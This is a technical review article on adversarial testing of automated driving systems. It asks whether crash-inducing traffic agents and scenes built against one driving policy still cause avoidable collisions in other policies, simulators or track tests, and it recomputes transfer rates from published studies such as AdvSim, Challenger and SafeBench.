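# Whether adversarial traffic strategies transfer across driving policies, simulators and physical tests

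## What an adversarial traffic agent is, and what can change between training and testing

An adversarial traffic agent is a simulated car, cyclist or pedestrian that researchers have trained or optimised to make an automated car crash. Testing in ordinary traffic finds faults slowly because crashes are rare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, calculate from 2018 figures that American drivers covered about 0.48 million miles for each police-reported crash. An adversarial agent causes a crash much sooner, but the result is harder to interpret because it may depend on the driving system or simulator used in training. Researchers usually check this by testing whether the crash transfers. They change the driving system, the simulator or the vehicle's physics, or recreate the scene on a test track, and see whether the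 crash happens again.

### The driving policy and the test loop

The driving policy is the software under test, which turns sensor data or a ready-made description of the scene into driving actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists its possible inputs as camera images, laser scans (LiDAR), radar, the car's own state, detailed maps and route instructions. Some policies output steering and throttle directly, while others output a path for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows. Engineers call a system with separate perception, planning and control modules a stack, whereas an end-to-end policy learns the whole mapping from input to output. Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the policy, so even a single crash is hard to attribute to the policy alone.

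A simulated test runs as a loop. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from real driving logs and describe one turn of its loop in *AETHER*. The simulator holds the position of every road user and uses these positions to render what the car's cameras and LiDAR would pick up. The policy plans a path from those images, and a motion model moves the car along the path. The other road users respond to the car's new position, and the loop starts again.

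Small differences feed back through this loop. When Li and colleagues repeated their test without changing anything, whether a collision occurred changed in 5% of episodes for one policy and 6% for another. A small difference in results between two policies or two simulators may therefore be noise.

### The adversary's problem

The adversary is the traffic participant whose motion someone trains or optimises to make the driving policy fail. Hold the driving policy π fixed, let θ stand for the adversary's adjustable parameters, and let τ be the record of one run, with a failure score F(τ) that is high for a collision and low for an uneventful drive. The adversary's problem is then

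$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

where C measures how far the behaviour strays from plausible traffic and ε is the most that the tester will accept. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, use this form for a related task, in which the optimiser chooses where cars start and where they are heading and leaves their driving style alone.

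Many studies build the limit into the reward, and the choice of reward affects what kind of failure the search finds. Chen and colleagues give the adversary the negative of the tested car's own reward, plus β times a penalty for breaking traffic rules. The tested car earns 100 for completing a lane change and loses 50 for a collision. With β at 1, the surrounding cars mostly block and squeeze the tested car. With β at 0.1, the car behind accelerates into it, even though the rear car would be at fault. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler reward, giving the adversary 1 point if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both do, and minus 1 if only the adversary does.

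Because the driving policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, like the road. This turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem that reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) can solve. It also causes the transfer problem, since the adversary learns what works against that policy. Chen and colleagues tested two lane-change policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A learned policy that succeeded in 99.2% of runs in ordinary traffic crashed in 90.6% of runs against its adversaries. A rule-based policy avoided most crashes but got stuck, and completed only 7.1% of its lane changes. Each policy faced 100 adversaries trained against it alone, so the results show that both policies have weaknesses, but not whether they share the same ones. Testing that requires taking an adversary built against one policy, the source policy, and running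 it against a different one, the target policy.

Work outside driving has explored the idea that a learned opponent might win by exploiting one policy's quirks. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained opponents against fixed policies for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker's odd posture had worked almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than through physical obstruction. Retraining the runner protected it against that adversary, but a new search found another.

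Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose strictly competitive games, noting that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving. This is one reason a crash alone is weak evidence that the driving policy is flawed.

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, found something similar at a simulated T-junction. They rewarded one adversary for collisions and for leaving the road, and another only for leaving the road. The tested cars' average rates of collision with other cars were 0.19 and 0.10 with the first adversary, and 0.55 and 0.40 with the second. These rates should be compared with caution because runs with the first adversary tended to end early, which Sharif and Marijan say left some later collisions uncounted.

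### One cut-in, step by step

In a cut-in, a car moves from the next lane into the space just ahead of the tested car. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a model of a careful, competent driver for this case. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) gives its parameters. In the model, the driver notices the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

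The rest of this example is made up. The tested car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the adversary at 20 m/s in the next lane. The source policy brakes exactly as hard as the model driver but starts 0.3 seconds later.

Ten times a second, the adversary receives the positions and speeds of both cars and chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. Early in training, its choices are nearly random. If it changes lane with a 35-metre gap, the source policy slows in time and the adversary receives no reward. If it swerves when the gap is only 5 metres, it hits the side of the tested car and receives the penalty for dangerous driving. Over repeated runs, it learns to change lane at a distance between these two. It holds 20 m/s in the middle of its lane while the tested car approaches from behind, then times its lane change to pass the 0.375-metre mark when the gap is 22.5 metres.

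From that gap, the source policy brakes 1.45 seconds later, when the gap has shrunk to 8 metres. The tested car needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the adversary's speed, so it hits the adversary from behind at a relative speed of 4.7 m/s. The model driver would have started braking with 11 metres left and had 1.5 metres to spare. The collision is therefore avoidable, meaning that a careful, competent driver would have prevented it.

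### Stored scenes, reactive adversaries, and open and closed loops

A tester can try this cut-in on another policy in two ways. The first is to save the adversary's path as a stored scene and replay it unchanged, whatever the target does. Creating a stored scene doesn't require a learned driver. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that first records the tested car's path and then computes an adversarial trajectory against that recording. The second is to use a reactive adversary, which keeps observing and responding to the car it attacks. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained car that chooses at each step whether to slow down, cruise or speed up, based on the tested car's position and speed.

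If the target approaches more slowly than the source did, a car replaying a stored path changes lane too far ahead to cause a crash, whereas a reactive adversary can wait until the gap is right. Failure to transfer is a stronger result for a reactive adversary, because it means that a whole way of driving, not just one stored path, no longer causes a crash.

Replaying recorded traffic can also cause crashes. Li and colleagues ran four driving policies through the same scenes twice, once with the other vehicles replaying their recorded motion and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks them. None of these vehicles was adversarial. Across 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of those under replay were rear-end crashes, in which a replayed vehicle drove into a tested car that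 had left its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change within the margin of error. Li and colleagues have not checked whether their reactive traffic matches real driving, but replayed traffic clearly does not, because it cannot respond to the tested car.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ in whether the tested policy drives the car. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded data, and the tester scores its planned path against the recorded motion. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan and the scene changes in response. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that open-loop tests never expose a policy to the consequences of its own actions. "Transfer" in an open-loop test can only mean that the target policy also plans a bad path when given the same recording. The test can't show whether the target would have recovered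 half a second later.

A closed-loop test can still use stored traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives simulated sensor data while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Papers also differ in what they call "open-loop". *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* uses the term for its tests with precomputed attacks, even though some of the policies it tests react to traffic.

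Open-loop results are a poor guide to closed-loop ones. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark with 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a finding by Waymo, the robotaxi company, that open-loop error tracks closed-loop failure within one family of models but not across different architectures, so the relation can't be relied on when studying transfer between different policies.

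### Three changes that can undo the cut-in

A tester could run the stored version of the cut-in against a target policy that reacts as fast as the model driver, 0.3 seconds sooner than the source. Two other variants keep that target. In one, a different simulator gives the car weaker brakes, with a peak deceleration of 5.5 m/s², so it needs a longer distance to stop. In the other, the test moves to a track, where a robot carries a dummy car along the stored path but runs 0.3 seconds late. The tested car covers 9 metres in that time, so the gap is 13.5 metres instead of 22.5.

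| Test | Gap when braking starts | Distance needed to match speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy, original simulator | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | Hits at 4.7 m/s |
| Target policy, which brakes 0.3 s earlier | 11.0 m | 9.5 m | Misses by 1.5 m |
| Same target, longer stopping distance | 11.0 m | 12.0 m | Hits at 3.3 m/s |
| Same target, robot 0.3 s late | 2.0 m | 9.5 m | Hits at 9.7 m/s |

Only the earlier braking removes the crash. Weaker brakes or a late robot brings it back, and a tester who merely counted collisions might wrongly record two successful transfers. The model driver reacts exactly as this target does, so it would crash in both cases too, and the collision is no longer avoidable. The original scene exposed slow braking, but with either of these changes it no longer separates a slow policy from a careful one. A second simulator may well model a detail like braking differently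 from the first. Had the robot run 0.3 seconds early, the gap would have been 31.5 metres and even the source policy would have stopped closing the gap in time.

A reactive adversary could still hit the target by waiting for a shorter gap, but it would have to cut in at less than about 21 metres, where the model driver crashes too. Collision counts therefore need a comparison. One is the baseline collision rate, which is how often the target crashes in the same scenes without the adversary. Another is the retained gain, which is the rise in the target's collision rate divided by the rise that an adversary built against the target itself would cause.

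### What survival would be evidence of

If the cut-in still caused avoidable collisions after a change of policy, simulator and medium, slow reaction to cut-ins would look like a weakness of driving policies in general, and a regulator or a rival manufacturer would have reason to care. A failure that disappears is harder to interpret, because it may be an artefact of a quirk in one policy, simulator or scoring rule, or a real fault that one system has and others lack. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) found that its adversary exposed a rule-based planner mainly to side impacts (42.86%), apparently because the planner keeps rigidly to its lane when another car cuts in. A planner with more freedom to move sideways might pass the same test, but the first planner's maker should still fix the fault.

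Results so far are mixed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reinforcement learning mainly finds the failure modes of one driving policy and does not transfer to unseen ones, though they tuned only the starting scene. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a learned adversary, left unchanged, stayed effective against two replacement planners, one a close variant of the original and the other with a different architecture.

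## Replaying stored attacks against other driving policies

The easiest way to test transfer is to replay stored scenes against another driving policy. Because the adversary can't adjust to the new target, a replay only shows whether the same recorded movement also defeats that target. Researchers usually report the target's collision rate on the transferred scenes, which is easy to misread.

### Retained gain

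Some collisions in a transferred scene have little to do with the adversary, because the target would have crashed in the original scene as well. A policy that already collides in 20% of ordinary scenes looks like an easy victim for any attack. The retained gain corrects for this by subtracting the target's baseline collision rate. It then divides by the rise that an attack built against the target itself would cause, since some policies are easier to attack than others. Write $b_t$ for the baseline rate of target $t$, and $r_{s \to t}$ for its collision rate in scenes built against source $s$. Then

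$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{r_{s \to t} - b_t}{r_{t \to t} - b_t}$$

At 100%, the borrowed scenes cause collisions as often as scenes made for the target policy. At 0%, they cause collisions only as often as the original scenes, and a negative value means the target crashes less often than in the original scenes. None of the studies below reports this ratio, so the values here come from applying the formula to their published collision rates.

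### AdvSim: one car's path and four driving systems

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) tested every pairing of four driving systems, so its results allow the full calculation. The experiment is old for this field, and all four designs date from 2020 or earlier. Its adversary is a search procedure rather than a learned agent. The search picks a fixed path for one vehicle, and nothing in the scene reacts afterwards.

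The scenes come from 5,000 driving logs recorded in several North American cities. From each log, Wang and colleagues took the six seconds in which the automated car had the most potential conflicts with moving vehicles, and set aside 409 of these scenes for testing.

For each scene, the program picks the nearest vehicle with enough room to move and samples 200,000 possible paths for it, using a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates. It discards every path that leaves the road, hits another road user or would hit the recording car if that car followed its human driver's original path. The last rule ensures that every finished scene has at least one safe response.

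The program then tries 75 paths using Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. For each trial, the program deletes the laser points that came from the moved vehicle, fills in the background behind it, adds simulated points at the new position and removes whatever the vehicle now hides from view. The driving system receives one second of this edited LiDAR data and plans the next five seconds. A path scores highly if the resulting plan leads to a collision or strays far from the human's path, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one.

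The scoring is open-loop. The program runs the plan alongside the other vehicles' stored paths for five seconds and counts a collision if the car touches another vehicle.

All four systems plan from LiDAR and a detailed map, and all learned from the same logs:

- IL (imitation learning) predicts the car's future positions directly.
- NMP (Neural Motion Planner) predicts a map of how costly each possible position would be.
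- PLT is a modular stack whose planner weighs up several readable safety costs.
- P3 predicts which areas other road users will occupy and plans around them.

The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each system collided within five seconds.

| Scenes built against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
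| NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

PLT collides in 22.2% of the scenes built against P3, 10.1 points above its baseline of 12.1%. Scenes built against PLT itself raise its collision rate to 31.6%, 19.5 points above the baseline. The retained gain is therefore 10.1 / 19.5, or 52%. The same calculation for P3's scenes on NMP gives 9.7 / 27.7, or 35%. The full set of retained gains, in per cent, is as follows.

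| Scenes built against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 100 | 9 | −13 | −7 |
| NMP | 94 | 100 | 12 | 23 |
| PLT | 17 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| P3 | 125 | 35 | 52 | 100 |

Averaged over the twelve cross-system pairs, transferred scenes raise the collision rate by 4.1 percentage points, while scenes built against the target raise it by 18.9 points, so about a fifth of the effect carries over to a different policy. Comparing the raw collision rates, which average 18.0% for transferred scenes and 32.8% for scenes built against the target, could misleadingly suggest that more than half does.

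One weakness of the ratio is that a small denominator exaggerates small differences, as in the IL column. Scenes built against IL raise its collision rate by only 4.8 points, or about 20 scenes out of 409. P3's scenes reach 125% on IL because they produce about five more collisions than IL's own, so neither that figure nor the 94% for NMP's scenes means much.

Retained gain also depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for attacks on the target policy. In a separate comparison on P3, a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines the best candidates) raised the collision rate only to 23.3%. Measured against that weaker attack, the same NMP scenes would retain 37% of the gain on P3 instead of 23%.

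Scenes built against IL leave PLT and P3 about 11 and 7 scenes below their baselines. Differences this small may be noise, but they could also be real. Wang and colleagues chose the original scenes for their potential conflicts, so moving a vehicle can clear the way for a system that would otherwise have hit it.

### Why attacks on P3 transfer best

Wang and colleagues report that scenes built against P3, the more robust system, transfer better. Of the scenes transferred to each of the other three systems, P3's produce the highest collision rate. A plausible explanation is that a search against a weak system can end with a scene that only a poor driver would fail, while a search against a robust system has to find something harder. If so, testers should build their attacks against the best policy they can get.

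The evidence for this is thin. P3 is robust in that it crashes least in the original scenes, but under attack it crashes about as often as PLT (32.0% and 31.6%). The pattern is also irregular below P3. PLT has a lower baseline crash rate than NMP, yet its scenes do less harm than NMP's to IL, and slightly less to P3.

Similarity between systems may also affect transfer. PLT uses the same backbone as P3, the part of the network that turns laser points and map data into features for the later stages. That might explain why P3's scenes retain 52% of the gain on PLT, the highest believable value in the table. The shared backbone can't be the whole explanation, because it should help in both directions, and PLT's scenes retain only 20% on P3.

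Wang and colleagues also report how far each plan ends up from the human's path after five seconds, and these distances cast some doubt on what the 52% represents. For PLT, the distance averages 5.10 metres in the original scenes, 7.32 metres in scenes built against PLT and 5.23 metres in scenes built against P3, so P3's scenes retain only 6% of the increase. The scenes built against PLT seem to push it off course. In those built against P3, PLT probably drives much as it does in the original scenes but more often finds a vehicle in its way. Distance and collisions can also change in opposite directions. IL's scenes move P3's plans further from the human's path, from 4.74 to 5.15 metres, while causing slightly fewer collisions.

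Most of the collisions also happen late in the plan. P3 collides within three seconds in 3.9% of the scenes built against it and within five seconds in 32.0%. A real car makes a new plan several times a second and would rarely drive the last two seconds of an old one. Wang and colleagues report transfer only for collisions within five seconds, so it is unknown whether the early collisions, which leave the car the least time to correct itself, transfer better or worse.

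Not every collision reflects bad planning, either. In one of their examples, P3 changes lane to avoid a reversing bus and another vehicle hits P3 from behind. That vehicle couldn't brake because it was following a stored path, the same problem Li and colleagues measured with replayed traffic.

Wang and colleagues left out an easy control, which was to move the same vehicle along a path chosen at random from the permitted set and replay that scene against all four systems. If a random path also raised PLT's collision rate by several points, part of P3's apparent success on PLT would come from simply disturbing the traffic rather than from finding a weakness.

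### Scenes built without a driving policy

AdvSim's search adapts each scene to one system's reactions, so poor transfer is unsurprising. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the driving policy out of the search, partly to save computing time. In the version that Xu and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), producing a single scene takes almost 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors. Rendering the camera images takes nearly half of that time, so rendering every candidate path for a driving model to judge would be impractical.

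Challenger starts from nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second recordings of real traffic, and picks a background vehicle at random to be the adversary. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, proposes a batch of paths for that vehicle. Xu and colleagues trained the model on a larger set of ordinary driving, so the paths resemble the way people drive. A controller and a basic motion model then simulate driving each path to make sure the vehicle could physically follow it.

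A simple rule scores each path, penalising it for leaving the road or touching anything and rewarding it for passing close to the tested car. Over several rounds, the program favours the best-scoring paths, adds some noise to them, uses the diffusion model to clean them up and scores them again. It then keeps the scene only if the adversary avoids every collision and the tested car could still drive its recorded path safely. Finally, a neural renderer produces video for six cameras.

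Xu and colleagues made 156 such scenes and ran four publicly available end-to-end models on them: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. In this open-loop test, each model sees camera images and plans three seconds ahead. Each scene supplies about 39 samples, or moments at which the model must plan. The table shows the percentage of plans that collide, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

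| Model | Original scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32 | 3.95 | 12-fold |
| VAD | 0.37 | 7.05 | 19-fold |
| SparseDrive | 0.16 | 1.03 | 7-fold |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16 | 1.67 | 10-fold |

Xu and colleagues calculate somewhat larger increases because they compare the adversarial scenes with the real footage. The re-rendered scenes are the fairer baseline because they come from the same renderer as the adversarial scenes. Re-rendering alone barely changes the collision rates, so strange-looking images are unlikely to cause the failures.

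All four models do worse, and since none of them was used in the search, no one model's quirks can have shaped the scenes. The effect ranges from 0.9 percentage points for SparseDrive to 6.7 for VAD. The retained gain can't put these figures on a common scale because its denominator requires attacks built against a particular model, and Xu and colleagues built none.

Xu and colleagues ran a control similar to the random-path control that AdvSim lacks. On 20 scenes, their full method made UniAD collide in 6.17% of samples. The rate was 0.80% without the scoring and repeated refinement, when the adversary simply followed a plausible path from the diffusion model. Changing how a vehicle moves therefore does little by itself. The scenes are dangerous because the adversary comes close, and they found that UniAD's collision rate varies with its distance from the adversary.

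### Scenes that are hard for every policy

Xu and colleagues also ran a pairwise test. They took a pool of generated scenes and kept only those in which one model, say UniAD, planned a collision in at least one sample. Then they counted how many of these scenes also made each of the other models fail at least once. The 2026 version prints the results, in per cent:

| Scenes kept because this model failed | UniAD | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
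|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| VAD | 68.8 | – | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| SparseDrive | 44.7 | 59.6 | – | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | – |

Xu and colleagues take these high rates as a sign that the models may share vulnerabilities. The rates are hard to interpret, though, because filtering for scenes where UniAD fails also keeps the scenes that are hard for every model.

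This effect can be large. Suppose a pool holds 40 hard scenes, in which any model fails 80% of the time, and 60 easy ones, in which any model fails 10% of the time. Within each group, the models fail independently. Model A fails in 32 hard scenes and 6 easy ones. Model B would fail in about 26 of those 38 scenes on average, or 69%, compared with 38% of the whole pool. The higher rate in the filtered scenes looks like successful transfer from A to B, although the models share only a tendency to fail more often in the hard scenes.

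Xu and colleagues don't report how often each model fails in the whole pool, before any filtering, but the pairwise rates almost determine it. UniAD fails in 68.8% of the scenes where VAD fails, and VAD fails in 81.5% of the scenes where UniAD fails. Both percentages count the scenes where both models fail, and they fit if UniAD failed in 81 scenes, VAD in 96 and both in 66. Extending this to the other pairs gives 94 failed scenes for SparseDrive and 100 for DiffusionDrive, and these four totals reproduce all twelve percentages exactly.

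The size of the pool is still unknown. If it consisted of the 156 published scenes, the models would fail in 52%, 62%, 60% and 64% of unfiltered scenes, in the order of the table. Most of the apparent transfer would then disappear. SparseDrive, for example, fails in 58.3% of the scenes where VAD fails, slightly less than its rate in the whole pool. Only two pairs, VAD with UniAD and SparseDrive with DiffusionDrive, would fail together much more often than expected by chance. Each model's failure rate in scenes where its partner fails would be 17 to 21 points above its rate in the whole pool.

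A larger pool would change part of this conclusion. The overlaps between the four sets of failures require a pool of at least 140 scenes, and in any pool that large, the two close pairs overlap more than chance would predict. The other four pairs would all do so only if the pool held more than about 180 scenes. Xu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that failures are shared within two pairs of models, but doubtful evidence that they are shared among all four. They also ran each model with its own default evaluation settings, so the two models in a pair might agree partly because they count collisions in the same way.

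Even a rate clearly above the unfiltered one wouldn't reveal the cause, as the made-up example shows. To separate a shared weakness from general difficulty, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the policies under test. The distance at closest approach would be a crude measure, and the time left to brake would be a better one. The tester would then compare equally difficult scenes that did and didn't defeat the source policy. If the target fails more often in the scenes that defeated the source, the two policies share a more specific weakness than trouble with hard scenes.

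A scene that is hard for every policy can still be a good test. When all four models fail, the result shows a serious and general weakness if the collision was avoidable, and no weakness otherwise.

Challenger's final check partly distinguishes these cases, because the recorded path stays free of collisions. But the person who drove that path never saw the adversary. If a car pulls out and stops just short of the tested car's lane, continuing at full speed turns out to be safe, although a careful driver would have braked. In an open-loop test, that braking might put the car in the way of recorded traffic behind it. Running a reference driver model through each scene, like the one in UN Regulation 157, would better indicate whether the collision was avoidable, provided that the model covers the manoeuvre.

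### Keeping scenes because several policies fail

SafeBench, a test platform built on the CARLA simulator, includes only scenes that transfer between driving agents. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) used four methods, one of them an adaptation of AdvSim, to generate 3,140 scenes from eight common types of pre-crash situation. They then ran four driving agents, all trained by reinforcement learning, through every scene and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed.

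The paper reports that the selected scenes have high transferability across driving algorithms, which is almost inevitable because the selection removed the scenes that failed to transfer. This selection makes sense for a platform meant to find dangerous scenes efficiently, but the result can't serve as evidence that attacks transfer. The share of scenes that passed the selection, 75% overall, is more informative.

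That share was highest, at 85.5%, for a rule-based generator that tries combinations of scene settings on a grid. It was 73.1% for the version of AdvSim and lowest, at 60.1%, for a reinforcement-learning method that chooses where a cyclist starts. This fits the idea that less specialised attacks transfer better, but the type of situation matters at least as much. In scenes where the tested car has to pass another vehicle, all four methods produced collision rates between 90% and 93% for the surrogate, the stand-in agent used to build and assess the attacks, and between 99% and 100% of the scenes passed the selection. Since four quite different methods produced such similar results, the situation itself is probably too hard for these agents, and the attack adds little.

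Selection also hides differences between the methods. The surrogate's collision rate ranged from 48.9% to 73.4% across methods before selection, and from 77.3% to 81.1% after.

Xu, Ding and colleagues then used the selected scenes to rank the same four agents they had used to select them. Every scene had already caused at least two of the four to crash, so their average collision rate had to be about 50% or more, however well they drive in general. It was 75%. The agent called PPO had the lowest rate, at 60.3%, while the others collided in 78% to 83% of scenes. PPO may well be the safest of the four, but its lead could partly come from the selection, which removed every scene in which only one agent crashed and so favours an agent that crashes where the others don't. Selecting scenes with one group of policies and ranking a different group would avoid this problem.

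### Similar faults without a shared path

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked Openpilot, which is driver-assistance software, and Autoware, an open-source stack meant for higher levels of automation. Both are closer to products than research models are. Their tool, Acero, again uses search rather than a learned agent. At each step, it tries several steering and speed commands for the attacking car in CARLA, rewinds the simulation after each one and keeps the command that most reduces the tested car's safety margin. The attacking car must obey traffic rules and may not hit anyone, so a successful attack makes the tested car leave its lane or crash into something else.

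In 7,000 test cases, Acero found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. Song and colleagues grouped these into 28 distinct manoeuvres and saw no path that made both systems crash. This is weak evidence about transfer because they tested the two systems on different tasks. Openpilot had to stay in its lane and follow a car, while Autoware had to deal with obstacles, lane changes, oncoming vehicles and pedestrians. They also didn't systematically replay attacks found on one system against the other, so the retained gain can't be calculated.

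The causes of the failures overlap more than the paths do. Four of the researchers reviewed the driving logs by hand and traced seven of the openpilot manoeuvres to the attacking car blocking the sensors' view and six to errors in perception, such as losing track of an obstacle. For Autoware, they traced six to a blocked view, four to perception and five to errors in planning. A replay test can therefore miss a kind of weakness that both systems share, because the view has to be blocked at a different moment for each system.

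Some of the planning errors were specific to one configuration of one program. In one case, Autoware failed to brake because its deceleration range setting defaulted to zero. When Song and colleagues changed it to three and repeated the same attack, the car reacted properly. There is no reason to expect an attack that relies on such an error to work on anything else.

Song and colleagues also replayed attacks against the same system under slightly different conditions, which gives a point of comparison for the results above. They took one attack from each of the 28 groups and repeated it in 14 kinds of weather. On average, the attacks still worked in 36.8% of conditions for openpilot and 22.9% for Autoware. When they instead added random errors of up to 5% to the attacking car's commands, the success rates were 25.4% for openpilot and 26.7% for Autoware.

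A stored attack can fail about three times out of four against the system it was built for, after a change that most drivers wouldn't notice. Some of these failures happened because the attacking car crashed or broke its own rules in bad weather before it could do any harm. Still, a failed replay against a different policy is weak evidence that the policy lacks the fault, since the original policy might also have survived a small change in timing. A fair test would replay each attack many times with small variations against both the original policy and the new one, and compare the two success rates.

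## Adversaries that react to a driving policy they were not trained on

An adversary that follows a stored path can miss a target that arrives slightly early or late, whereas a reactive adversary can adjust. How well it adjusts to a new target depends on whether it learned in training how danger generally varies with distance and speed, or only how one policy tends to behave.

### The cut-in against a slower car

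The made-up cut-in shows both possibilities. Suppose the adversary starts 72.5 metres ahead of the source policy, which closes in at 10 m/s. After five seconds the gap is 22.5 metres, and the adversary changes lane. The new target reacts as slowly as the source but drives at 27 m/s instead of 30. An adversary following a stored path still changes lane after five seconds, but the gap is then 37.5 metres, which gives the target plenty of room.

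A reactive adversary can wait for a shorter gap, but at the lower speed the cut-in causes an avoidable collision only if the gap is between about 13.3 and 15.4 metres. With more room, even the slow target brakes in time, and with less, the model driver crashes too. For the source, the range was about 21 to 24 metres. An adversary that has learned to cut in at 22.5 metres therefore fails against the target, even though the target has the same fault as the source. It succeeds only if it has learned how the right gap depends on the closing speed, which it did not need to learn against a source that always drove at 30 m/s.

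Real adversaries do seem to train on a narrow set of situations. Chen and colleagues compared the positions and speeds that occurred in ordinary and adversarial runs of their lane-change test, and the adversarial runs covered a much smaller range. An adversary that keeps steering towards the few situations in which its target policy fails learns little about other situations, which it may face against a different policy.

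Adversaries also used different tactics against different policies. Against the rule-based policy, most adversaries blocked the way ahead while the car behind closed the gap. The learned policy drove erratically under attack, sometimes hitting a car in front and sometimes stopping even though it had room to change lanes. An adversary that has learned only to block might never make another policy crash.

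### Small gains against a rule-based planner

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDiffuser*, tried attacks on planners other than the source, and their comparison includes an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. They used eight-second extracts from nuScenes, with two seconds of history and six seconds of simulation, and compared four methods:

- AdvSim searches directly for the actions of an attacking car.
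- STRIVE also searches, but only among movements that a learned model of ordinary traffic can produce.
- Adv-RL is the reinforcement-learned adversary, a network that controls background cars individually and reacts as the scene unfolds.
- AdvDiffuser, their own method, is also reactive. A diffusion model moves all the background cars together, while a small second network estimates which movements will lead to a collision and nudges the diffusion model towards them.

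The attacks were trained on one of three planners. One is rule-based and follows a lane map. The other two, SimNet and TrafficSim, are neural networks that other researchers designed to imitate human traffic, but here they drive the tested car.

The published transfer table has two header rows, and neither is labelled as the source, meaning the policy the attacks were built against. The upper row must be the source, because under its "Rule-based" heading, 17.77% of AdvSim's background cars collide with each other or leave the road. Xie and colleagues report exactly the same total elsewhere for attacks built against the rule-based planner.

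The rule-based planner collided in 8.45% of scenes in the original recorded traffic. This baseline lets us calculate the retained gain, the share of the rise in collisions that remains when the attack comes from a different source.

| Method | Collision rate, trained on the rule-based planner | Trained on SimNet | Trained on TrafficSim | Retained gain, from SimNet | Retained gain, from TrafficSim |
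|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% | 77% | 74% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% | 59% | 84% |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% | 109% | 55% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% | 100% | 118% |

Adv-RL raises the collision rate by 2.11 percentage points when it trains on the rule-based planner but by only 1.17 points when it trains on TrafficSim, so it loses 45% of its effect. Xie and colleagues compare the raw collision rates and describe the losses as slight. Adv-RL's raw rate falls by only 9% because most of the collisions would have happened without any adversary.

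Even that figure is based on very few crashes. Nearly all the published rates fit a test set of 426 scenes, which would mean 36 crashes in recorded traffic, 45 with Adv-RL trained on the rule-based planner and 41 with Adv-RL trained on TrafficSim. Training on the planner would therefore add nine crashes, and training on TrafficSim instead would lose four of them. AdvDiffuser's apparent success is just as uncertain, because the 118% comes from two extra crashes.

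Only AdvSim raises the number of crashes enough for a meaningful comparison. It adds 43 crashes when it attacks the rule-based planner directly, and 33 or 32 when it has trained on one of the other planners. The best evidence of transfer to the rule-based planner therefore comes from a search method rather than either reactive adversary. The baseline comes from replayed traffic, which may cause more crashes than ordinary reactive traffic would. If so, all four methods have a larger effect than these figures show.

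### Training on a similar planner

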